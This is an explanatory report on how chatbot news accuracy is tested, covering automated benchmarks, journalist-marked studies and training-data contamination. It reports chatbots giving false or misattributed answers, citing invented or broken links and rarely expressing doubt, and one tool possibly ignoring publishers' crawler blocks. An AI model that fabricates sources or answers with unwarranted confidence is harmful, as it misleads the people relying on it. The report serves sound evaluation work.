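The rule about combining articles has also produced some strange questions. In one, a model has to subtract the number of defendants in the Gisèle Pelicot trial from the number of soldiers in a Bastille Day parade. Such questions test whether a model can find two figures and do arithmetic with them, but they are a weaker test of how well it answers the questions people would ordinarily ask about the news.

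### Questions from a single outlet

Suzgun and colleagues used a simpler method. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions a day for each service. Six commercial chatbots answered the questions with web search on, usually within a day of publication.

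The four best chatbots scored between 90.4% and 95.6%. With search switched off, models got 51% to 61% right, against 20% for random guessing, so they could infer a good deal from the answer options. When the researchers removed the options from a later day's questions, scores fell by 16% to 17% on average.

Gemini 3 Flash, the model that wrote the questions, scored highest. It beat Grok 4 by only 0.6 points, and Suzgun and colleagues warn that a model may find its own phrasing easier to handle. Test designers can avoid this possible bias by leaving the model that writes the questions out of the ranking.

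Using one outlet makes it clear where each answer comes from, but it also means that only that outlet's version counts as correct. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% against 89% to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots often relied on English pages that gave different details from the BBC Hindi article. Some of those details may have been right, but they were marked wrong whenever they differed from the answer key.

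One Turkish question, like some OKBench questions, was about an old fact. It came from a report on a mayor's resignation but asked when the mayor's district, Keçiören, had separated from a neighbouring one.

The researchers also wrote questions with a false premise by changing a detail of a news event. A good answer has to correct the mistake. Models that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these. A question writer can therefore write a much harder question from the same article without looking for a more obscure fact.

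### Questions from professional fact-checks

Fact-checkers publish a claim with a verdict and the evidence for it, so a test built on their work does not need a model to decide what is true. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) built *VeriTaS*, a benchmark of this kind with 25,000 claims in 54 languages, many with images or videos. They add 1,000 claims per quarter and have committed to doing so until at least the end of 2028. Their pipeline has seven automatic stages.

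| Stage | What the pipeline does | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collects fact-checks that publishers have labelled in a standard format | 398,000 |
| 2 | Keeps those from members of two professional fact-checking networks | 335,000 |
| 3 | Downloads the full articles | 208,000 |
| 4 | Finds the post or page where each claim appeared | 94,000 |
| 5 | Rewrites each claim as a clear statement | 72,000 |
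| 6 | Converts the verdict to a common scale | 36,000 |
| 7 | Writes corrected versions of false or misleading claims | 17,000 corrected claims |

The pipeline did not reject everything that drops out between stages, because the team stopped processing once it had enough claims.

In stage 6, four models from different companies read the fact-check and score the claim from −1 to 1 on whether it is true, whether it leaves out important context and whether it presents any image or video correctly. A score of 0 means that there is not enough information. Each model's lowest score becomes its overall score, and the pipeline averages the four overall scores. If the models disagree by more than one point, the pipeline discards the claim.

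People then scored 204 of the claims by the same procedure. Their scores matched the pipeline's 97.5% of the time when grouped as positive, negative or uncertain. Each of the four models alone matched people's scores between 95.7% and 97.1% of the time, so using several models improved agreement slightly. The comparison shows that the models interpret fact-checks much as people do. It was not meant to test whether the fact-checkers were right.

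Fact-checkers rarely publish on claims that turn out to be true, and only about 0.3% of the fact-checks yield one. In Stage 7, a model therefore uses the fact-checker's evidence to correct false claims, and these corrected claims make up about half of the benchmark. Without them, a model could do well by calling everything false. Gemini 3.1 Pro leans toward calling claims false when it has no web access. It put 81% of all claims in the right category, but its average error was much higher on sound claims (1.21) than on false and misleading ones (0.05).

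That error is the mean squared error. Like the Brier score, it averages squared differences, so lower is better. If the answer key is 1 and the model answers −1, that answer's squared error is (−1 − 1)² = 4. A model that always answers 0 has a mean squared error of about 1.

Rothermel and colleagues used these errors to look for signs of memorisation. Without web access, the models' average error rose from about 0.6 for claims published before their training cutoffs to more than 0.8 for later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. The same rise appears among text-only claims, which suggests that it isn't just because more of the newer claims involve video and AI-made images, which might make them harder. The rise also begins at different dates for models with different cutoffs, as one would expect if the models had learned about the older claims in training.

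GPT-5.2's stated cutoff is 31 August 2025. About 30% of the LiveNewsBench questions that Braintrust used concern events from May to August 2025. If the verified set has a similar spread of dates, some of the answers in GPT-5.2's 21.5% may have come from its training data, and the rest would be guesses like the one on the dock question.

Web search considerably reduced the errors of most models. On claims from the first quarter of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's error fell from 0.45 to 0.18, the best result. A model would have an error of 0.18 if it completely reversed true and false in one of about 22 answers and got the rest exactly right. Researchers have to exclude pages published after the claim from these searches, because a model could otherwise find the fact-check and copy its verdict.

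### Tracing each fact to its first report

LiveNewsBench groups articles by event but does not establish which reporter first found a fact, or how. Five articles about one event may all repeat one agency's story, so a question that combines two of them may rest on a single source. Braintrust saw signs of this repetition when it raised the limit on search results from five to 20 of each type. The longer lists had more repeated text and a smaller proportion of different websites.

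A person or a program traces a fact by following the links and attributions in each article back to the earliest record. The pipeline would then store that record with its date, the name of whoever established the fact, and how, for example by interview or from a document.

Suppose someone does this for the Kelso Point question and finds a contract notice from 20 August 2026 in which the port authority names Tarn & Lowe to inspect the bridge. The answer is still correct, but a model with a September cutoff could have seen the notice and guessed the firm, even though the bridge did not close until November. The question writer could drop the question or use the diver's name as the answer instead, if no earlier record connects her to the bridge.

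Tracing claims to their original sources would also help correct the answer key. The official result of the Dutch election would show whether Forum for Democracy gained three seats or four, whatever the articles in the cluster reported. If an outlet had miscopied a figure from an interview or a court order, checking the original would reveal the error.

Finding the first report of each fact would probably shrink the supply of questions. At stage 4, the VeriTaS pipeline discarded 105,000 fact-checks, more than half of those it processed, because it could not obtain a usable copy of the post or page where the claim appeared. Finding the first report of a fact is a different task, but deleted pages and missing links would make it harder too.

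A pipeline that starts from first reports could also use stories missing from LiveNewsBench's sources. Wikipedia's volunteers are unlikely to list the vote to close the swimming pool in Marlow Ferry, and the local paper would not be among the 100 outlets.

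## What happens when journalists write the questions and mark the answers?

Automated pipelines usually mark a chatbot by comparing its reply with a short answer in a key. Journalists and fact-checkers can read the whole reply and judge everything in it. In an early test of this kind, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that ChatGPT-4o correctly answered 78% of questions about the 2024 UK general election. It also warned that other ways of judging accuracy would give different results, and later tests have confirmed this.

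### Questions the public asks

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The organisers took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and did not select them for difficulty. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages, but they lifted the blocks for the test.

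A total of 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source does not have). A factual error was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and a problem of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

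The last column of this table comes from the EBU's published counts for general factual accuracy, which leave out misquotation.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall but had the fewest significant factual errors. Its main problem was that it often cited no sources, or cited sources that did not support its claims. It also misquoted people more often than the other products. The products ran on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their makers have since replaced, so the scores reflect the products as they were in mid-2025.

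Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks fewer questions but repeats them. Its staff put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, which comes to about 1,540 answers per chatbot. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) puts the number of models at five, which would make about 7,700 answers in all. The questions range from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact wrote its own benchmark answers, and its staff marked the replies by hand on five criteria:

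- factuality
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency from day to day and between wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation

The first results, in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), were mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects, but they sometimes gave an old figure or policy as the current one. Several also described a rule that applies in one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them, which could mislead someone about their rights. In a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, which testers cannot detect if they ask each question only once.

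### Finding the article behind a quotation

In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a narrower test. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

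Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The researchers checked by hand whether each answer gave the right article, publisher and web address. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links.

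Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, so the study also tested whether a tool would decline to answer when it could not read the source. For Perplexity Pro, 90 of the 200 excerpts came from sites that blocked its crawler. The researchers expected it to decline these, but it correctly identified nearly a third of them. It may have ignored the blocks or found the text elsewhere.

A tool can credit the wrong outlet and still describe the news correctly, so these error rates are a weak measure of general factual accuracy. They matter more to someone tracing a fact to its original source. Some tools cited copies on Yahoo News or AOL, even when the original publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company.

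### Questions built on false claims

The American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how chatbots handle foreign propaganda. They used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and collected 180 answers.

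NPR compared each answer with NewsGuard's fact-checks on three criteria: whether it began with a correct reply or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer as a "debunk" if it met all three criteria, a "complete fail" if it met none, and "muddled" if it met only some. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

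The chatbots also did better than search engines, though NPR used a looser standard for that comparison. A chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass. AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the ordinary results, and Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

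The "muddled" category covers answers that a reader could easily misunderstand. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that the claim lacked official confirmation.

In February 2026, Full Fact's reporters began a trial in which they question chatbots just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards, to separate the chatbots' own judgement from what they copy from published fact-checks. In August, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and 6 from after. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, then corrected themselves once the fact-check was online.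 Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate.

Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel. It also said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The first objection is fair for two of the three Gemini models. The retest is weaker evidence, because by then Gemini could have found Full Fact's articles.

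### What a reader catches and an answer key misses

Full Fact also asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. An automated marker that looked only for "no" would have marked this answer correct.

Journalists can also recognise an unsuitable source. In the EBU study, when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news. The link led to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information in the answer. A program could be built to check links, but it would also need to recognise satire to catch both errors.

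Human markers miss errors too. Journalists in the EBU study said working through a single answer could take several hours, and NPR checked only the main claims in each answer. The broadcasters' project teams reviewed every significant problem a journalist had flagged, which would catch false alarms more reliably than missed errors. Automated tests are also better at finding the cause of an error, since they can record each search, whereas the journalists saw only the finished answer.

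Markers may also disagree about what counts as a slant or as enough context. The EBU gave its markers shared definitions, examples and briefings, but did not publish how often two of them agreed on the same answer. NPR and the Tow Center did not publish this either, although the Tow Center's markers had less to disagree about, since checking whether a link leads to the article takes little judgement. Markers of whole news answers would probably agree less often than the people who checked LiveNewsBench and VeriTaS, who had simpler judgements to make.

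Disagreement between markers affects the EBU's overall figure of 45% more than its ranking of the assistants. Each broadcaster marked all four assistants, so a strict newsroom would have lowered every assistant's score. Stricter or more lenient markers could have changed the overall figure considerably, but Gemini would very likely still have come last.

### Many answers to few questions

Marking by hand limits how many questions a test can include. The EBU and NPR each used 30 questions and Full Fact used 22, while OKBench produced 2,350 from a single day's news. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report on 151,872 answers about the American midterm elections. At an hour per answer, one person would need about 73 years of full-time work to mark them.

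The EBU collected 2,709 answers, but to only 30 questions, which varied widely in difficulty. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Replacing the World Cup question with one as hard as the trade war question would raise the average rate of these problems by 1.3 percentage points. In NPR's test, each chatbot gave only 30 answers, so a single answer changes its score by more than 3 points.

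A small set of questions can still reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, and automated tests can then measure how common those errors are. For example, a pipeline could generate hundreds of questions about rules that differ between England and Scotland.

### The publishers' stake

News publishers want payment for their work, control over how AI companies use it, and readers who visit their sites. A finding that chatbots distort the news helps them argue for all three. The EBU study's foreword mentions that the *Financial Times* has lost 25% to 30% of its traffic from search, and includes requests for more control over publishers' content, prominent links and attention from regulators. In July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited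 the previous year's 45% figure to support its account of the campaign.

This interest shows more in the study's design than in its marking. The prompts asked assistants to use the broadcasters' material, and one criterion was whether an answer attributed opinions to the broadcaster. An accurate answer with no source counted towards the 45% just as a false one did. Publishers care about credit, but readers also need sources to check an answer, so this choice is defensible.

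Several features of the study make deliberate bias less likely. The journalists did not know which assistant they were marking, the questions were ordinary, and the EBU published its counts for each criterion. Readers who think sourcing was given too much weight can use those counts to calculate that 17% of answers had a significant factual error, excluding misquotations. NPR, one of the 22 broadcasters, ran its own test a year later, and the results favoured the chatbots.

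Full Fact, a charity, has different interests, since it builds AI tools for fact-checking and campaigns for changes that would make bad information rarer (Full Fact, 2026). Automated tests can also be biased, for instance when a model is ranked on questions it wrote itself. It would be useful for people outside both industries to re-mark a sample of the same answers as a check.

### Why the headline percentages cannot be compared

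Suppose a chatbot correctly says that Marlow Ferry's council voted 6 to 3 to close the pool, but gives no source. LiveNewsBench would mark the answer correct, but the EBU would record a significant problem. Under the Tow Center's rules, an answer that names the right article and publisher but omits the link is "correct but incomplete".

| Test | When the chatbots answered | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failures |
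|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | February 2025 | Identify the article behind an excerpt | A wrong article, publisher or link | Over 60% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Common questions about the news | A significant problem on any criterion | 45% |
| NPR | July 2026 | Questions about false stories | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |

The tests behind these figures covered different products and set different tasks, so they do not show that chatbots improved from 60% wrong to 25% wrong in 17 months. The Tow Center left publishers' blocks in place, while the EBU's broadcasters removed theirs. The share of adversarial questions also matters. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of election answers, made a quarter of its prompts for each state adversarial, while the EBU used none.

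Counting an answer as a failure if it misses any one of several criteria also raises the failure rate. If an answer had a 10% chance of failing each of five unrelated criteria, it would fail at least one of them 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

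News coverage often ignores these differences. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) gives the Tow Center's error rates, says they "have not improved", and cites the Forum AI study in support. That study used different questions and a different marking method, so it cannot show whether the tools had become better at identifying articles.

Even when one newsroom repeats its own test, the comparison is imperfect. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers in their first study, published in February 2025, and in 37% of the answers in the BBC's share of the EBU study. The organisers had to choose questions further in advance the second time, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. The assistants probably improved, but easier questions may account for part of the 14-point fall.

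## Does a date after the training cutoff prove that a model has not seen the answer?

Many live benchmarks rely on the argument that if a model's training data ends in August and a claim first appears in October, the model cannot have learned whether the claim is true. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), which introduces a regularly updated biology benchmark, describes new test items of this kind as "guaranteed to be absent from training data". The fact-checking benchmark VeriTaS relies on the same argument.

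A date after the training cutoff is, on its own, weak evidence that a model has not seen the answer, because older text sometimes already settles the claim and training data sometimes runs past the stated cutoff.

### Writing a fact-check from memory

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, tested the argument on 901 English claims from the last quarter of 2025, all of which professional fact-checkers had examined. For each claim and each of six models, the test had three steps:

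1. The model writes a fact-check of the claim without looking anything up.
2. GPT-4o-mini extracts the evidence from the model's article and from the human fact-checker's article.
3. A program pairs each piece of the model's evidence with at most one piece of the human's, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity.

The score is the total similarity divided by the number of pieces of human evidence. Suppose the fact-checker used four pieces of evidence, and the model's article matches three of them with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.6. The article can have at most four matches, however long it is.

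The researchers measured similarity in three ways. One compares the words, and the other two compare numerical summaries of the meaning. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated for a model only if it scored at least 25% on the word measure and at least 60% on both meaning measures.

They then had each model check the claims with Google search and give a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Most of the claims were false, so they scored the verdicts with Macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, and each F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is how often the model is right when it gives that verdict, and recall is the share of claims deserving that verdict that receive it.

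| Model | Stated cutoff | Claims flagged | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, other claims | Macro-F1, 154 clean claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% | 61.2% | 49.9% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | unknown | 20.31% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | 22.97% | 56.4% | 46.8% | 39.1% |
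| Qwen3.5-122B | unknown | 29.30% | 57.5% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

Every model did better on its flagged claims than on the rest. The largest gap was 11.34 points, for Gemini 3 Flash, while the gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 were small enough to be chance. Because most claims were not flagged, leaving out the flagged ones would lower a model's overall accuracy by only about 1 to 3 points. The drop would be largest for Qwen3.5-122B, at 3.2 points, because its accuracy was 10.88 points higher on the 29.3% of claims that were flagged (10.88 × 0.293 ≈ 3.2).

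He and colleagues also report that contamination changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest Macro-F1 on flagged claims and GPT-5.2 the highest on the others. This is weak evidence, because different claims were flagged for each model, so the models were compared on different sets of claims. The top three models on the other claims were also within about 0.3 points of each other, and the ranking by accuracy hardly changed.

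The last column is a fairer comparison because it covers the same 154 claims for every model, those that stayed below all three thresholds for all six models. DeepSeek V3.2 came first with a macro-F1 of 55.9%, slightly more than it scored on its flagged claims. Of the 154 claims, 105 were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be right 68% of the time, more often than the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, at 64%. That program's macro-F1 would be only 27%, because macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts, and the program would get 81% for "refuted" and zero for the other two.

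### Published facts and facts a model can work out

In December 2025, fact-checkers looked into a claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The claim was true, but the event was three years old. Scarborough had called off its 2022 display for fear of distressing a visiting walrus, and the BBC had covered the story at the time. Although the claim was on a list of new claims, any model trained on the news of 2022 could have seen the answer.

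A month earlier, fact-checkers had examined a claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. No older article could have reported whether he had. But a model that has learned that he was born in March 2006 and that the Constitution requires senators to be at least 30 can work out that he would be too young and conclude that the claim is false.

A model could have seen the answer to the walrus question, because it was already published. It could only have inferred the answer to the Senate question, and that inference is not certain. A 19-year-old is very unlikely to announce a Senate run because he is too young to serve, but he still could, so somebody has to check whether he did.

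A model can sometimes check a new claim against older information. For example, fact-checkers examined a claim that British residents over 60 can get a free television licence for life. A model could refute it from the rules in force since 2020, which limit free licences to some people aged 75 and over, but only if those rules have not changed since its training data ended.

These examples come from a case study of four claims that the method flagged for all six models, so they do not show how common each type is. GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in October 2023, two years before the claims, yet it had more flagged claims than GPT-5.2, whose data ends in August 2025. If the flags mainly reflected recent reporting in the training data, GPT-5.2 should have had more. Most of them probably come from older facts and inference, and some from writing style. GPT-4o-mini had many more flagged claims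 than GPT-5.2 on the measure that compares words, but slightly fewer on one of the two that compare meaning.

### Is inference contamination or reasoning?

He and colleagues count a claim as contaminated whenever the model can supply enough of the evidence from memory, including by inference. They do so because automated fact-checking is mainly meant for new events, where the hard part is finding evidence, and a model that already knows the evidence can skip that part. Two models' search records support this. Qwen3.5-122B switched to a different aspect of the topic 0.89 times per claim on claims flagged as contaminated and 1.24 times on other claims. Gemini 3 Pro switched 1.22 and 1.54 times, respectively.

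The human fact-checker, however, also refuted the Senate claim from a birth date and an age limit. That was good work, and it would be strange to call the same reasoning contamination when a model does it. *LiveBrowseComp* distinguishes such reasoning from contamination, and notes that a model can solve even uncontaminated questions if it knows enough about the world.

Which view is right depends on what the score is meant to measure. In a test of search, a question is poor if the model can answer it without searching, whether it saw the answer or worked it out. In a test of whether a model's statements are true, a sound inference deserves full credit. In a test of abstention, the Senate question would be unfair, because a model that answers "no" has good grounds and is not making anything up. It therefore makes sense to label questions that a model can answer by inference and report their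 scores separately. A test of new facts should leave out questions whose answers were already published.

### Could the flagged claims simply be easier?

A model is more likely to have learned an old, well-documented fact in training, but such a fact is also easier to find by searching. Dozens of pages describe the rules on television licences, so a model with a search engine would probably judge that claim correctly even if it had not learned the rules in training. Higher scores on flagged claims could therefore come from easier searches as well as from memory.

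He and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the claims' numerical summaries. The average similarity was 88.2% among flagged claims, 89.9% among the others and 87.9% between the two groups. This shows that the claims have similar topics and style, but two claims about the same politician can be worded alike and differ greatly in difficulty. A better control would be to compare two models on claims flagged for only one of them. If memory explains the gap, only that model should do better than usual, whereas both should if the claims are easy.

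The flags are also rough. To choose the 60% threshold, the researchers asked two people with training in journalism or fact-checking to judge 180 of the claims. The two agreed with each other on 97.8% of them. At that threshold, one measure of meaning matched their judgements 75.6% of the time and the other 82.2%. These rates may overstate the flags' accuracy, because the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on the same 180 claims. The rates also depend on the share of claims that people judged contaminated. If that share had been a quarter, a program that called every claim clean would have matched their judgements 75% of the time.

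Requiring all three measures to agree probably removes many false flags but misses more real cases. The range of 17% to 29% is better read as a sign that the problem is common than as a precise count.

### When does a model's knowledge end?

A model's stated cutoff can mean different things. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. A question writer who relied on the February date could choose an event from May 2025 that was already in the training data.

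Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimate models' training cutoffs from the models' own answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had DeepSeek-V3 write 8,415 questions from a selection of them. Human reviewers kept the 1,713 questions that they judged nobody could reliably have answered before the event, such as one about the final score of a tennis match between Andy Murray and Matteo Berrettini. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because it is the same every year, and one about which character Volodymyr Zelensky had voiced in *Paddington*, because the film was years older than the article.

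Each model answers from memory and may say that it does not know. DeepSeek-V3 scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the answer key, and a program then looks for dates when the average score changes sharply. The researchers treat a sharp fall as a likely cutoff in the training data. The results below come from their paper and, for newer models, from Pęzik and colleagues' online leaderboard.

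| Model | Stated cutoff | Falls detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June and October 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022 and January 2025 |

The last drop in a model's scores usually comes before its stated cutoff or close to it, which is reassuring, but the model may still know something about later events. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.50 on events from December 2024, 0.62 on those from February 2025 and still 0.46 on those from April. GPT-5 averaged 0.36 and 0.29 on events from October and November 2024, after its stated cutoff, before dropping to 0.03 in December. With about 30 questions a month, an average of 0.29 is only about four full answers, so luck may explain some of GPT-5's score.

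A model can also decline to answer a question even when it has seen the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions about events after the last detected fall in its score. Developers may train a model to refuse questions about events after a given date, even if its training data included some later text. A low score can therefore mean either that a model has not seen the answers or that it declines to give them.

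*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models with 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. The researchers fit each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts high, slopes down and then stays low. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's cutoff as 30 April 2026, but the model's line does not reach its low level until June, which suggests that its training data included some facts first published in May. When the researchers redrew the questions at random 1,000 times, at least nine in ten draws also gave June.

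The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker, though it looks more striking. Its official cutoff is 16 February 2026, and its accuracy also reaches the low level in June. However, the method requires at least two low months and stops at the month of release, July, so June was the latest possible estimate. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimates match the official dates.

The same method puts the limit for Qwen3.5-122B at December 2025, although the plausible range runs from February 2025 to January 2026. This model had the most flagged claims in the fact-checking study, and its developer had not stated a cutoff. Some of the claims from late 2025 may have been in its training data. Without this model, the share of flagged claims ranges from 17% to 23%.

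A model may learn facts from after its cutoff during later stages of training. *LiveBrowseComp* warns that developers can add major world events this way within days. Its question writers therefore check how obscure each fact is, using figures such as audience size and the amount of mainstream coverage.

### When rewording hides the fall

The absence of a fall in accuracy after a model's training cutoff does not prove that a benchmark is free of material the model has seen. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows why. The researchers had the model o4-mini write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, then gave them to eight models with different cutoffs. On average, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points after the cutoffs.

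The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers. This time, all three models tested did worse after their cutoffs, though only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. With papers and models from an earlier study, scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Both formats used the same kind of source material, so the fall depended on the question format.

Part of the explanation may be that the two formats test different things. The questions written by o4-mini needed at least five steps of reasoning, and having read a paper may not help much with those. Rewording questions without changing their answers gives more direct evidence. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, scores are known to fall clearly after the cutoff, but that fall disappeared once o4-mini had rewritten the problem statements.

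The researchers also reworded multiple-choice questions about events from Wikipedia's news archive, keeping the options and answers the same. The table shows the change in accuracy after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

Only GPT-4o-mini had a large fall before rewording, and about two-thirds of that fall remained afterward. The other changes are small enough that they may be partly due to chance. Rewording seems to weaken the signal for news facts without reliably removing it. Pęzik and colleagues found very large falls with model-written questions, most likely because each was a plain request for one fact, with no options to guess from.

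A further experiment used 40 papers known to be in the training data of the open model OLMo 2. For each question, the researchers estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions written by a model. A question can therefore come from training material even when its source does not rank as the main influence on the answer. Zhang and colleagues stress that the lack of a fall in accuracy after the cutoff does not rule out contamination, though a sharp fall is still useful evidence that a model knew the earlier answers.

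### A check before using a question

Neither the date nor the pattern of scores is enough to show that a model has not seen the answer, so a question writer has to check each question. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a set of recommendations for benchmark designers, advises checking whether a model has already seen a test's source material, as well as its questions. Three checks together address most of the problems above.

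To check whether models can already answer a question, the writer can give it to several of them without web access. The writer uses an open format and tells the models to answer even if unsure, so that refusals don't hide what they know. LiveNewsBench did not filter its questions this way, so it included some that models could guess.

One right answer is not enough reason to discard a question, because the model may have guessed. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly will get at least one of five independent attempts right 67% of the time, but four or more only 0.7% of the time. In practice, a model tends to repeat the same guess, so it is better to test several models than to ask one repeatedly.

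**A test needs a guessing baseline.** For a question with four options, the baseline is at least 25%. Open questions also have one. One Polish model got full marks on 7.9% of 252 open questions about events after its cutoff, through lucky guesses or marking errors. The baseline can be much higher for numbers. Li, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for companies' quarterly earnings per share and accepted answers within five cents or 10%, whichever was larger. The model was right 31% of the time on results published after its estimated knowledge limit, probably because earnings often resemble those of earlier quarters.

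The most useful baseline is an older model whose training data ended long before the event. *FinCutBench* includes four such models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, and their accuracy stays close to 25%. Newer models' scores therefore probably didn't fall just because the later questions were harder. But an older model is usually weaker at reasoning, so it can miss an inference that a newer one would make.

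**One check is to search for earlier reports of the same fact.** For each recent page that a question depends on, reviewers for *LiveBrowseComp* look for an older page with the same information. If they find one for every recent page, they discard the question. The search should also cover facts that reveal the answer, like the contract notice in the Kelso Point example.

The results are most informative in combination:

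| Older model, offline | Newer model, offline | Earlier report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Found | The answer was already published |
| Right | Right | Not found | The answer is easy to guess or infer |
| Wrong | Right | Found | The newer model saw the report |
| Wrong | Right | Not found | Better reasoning, luck or a later cutoff than stated |
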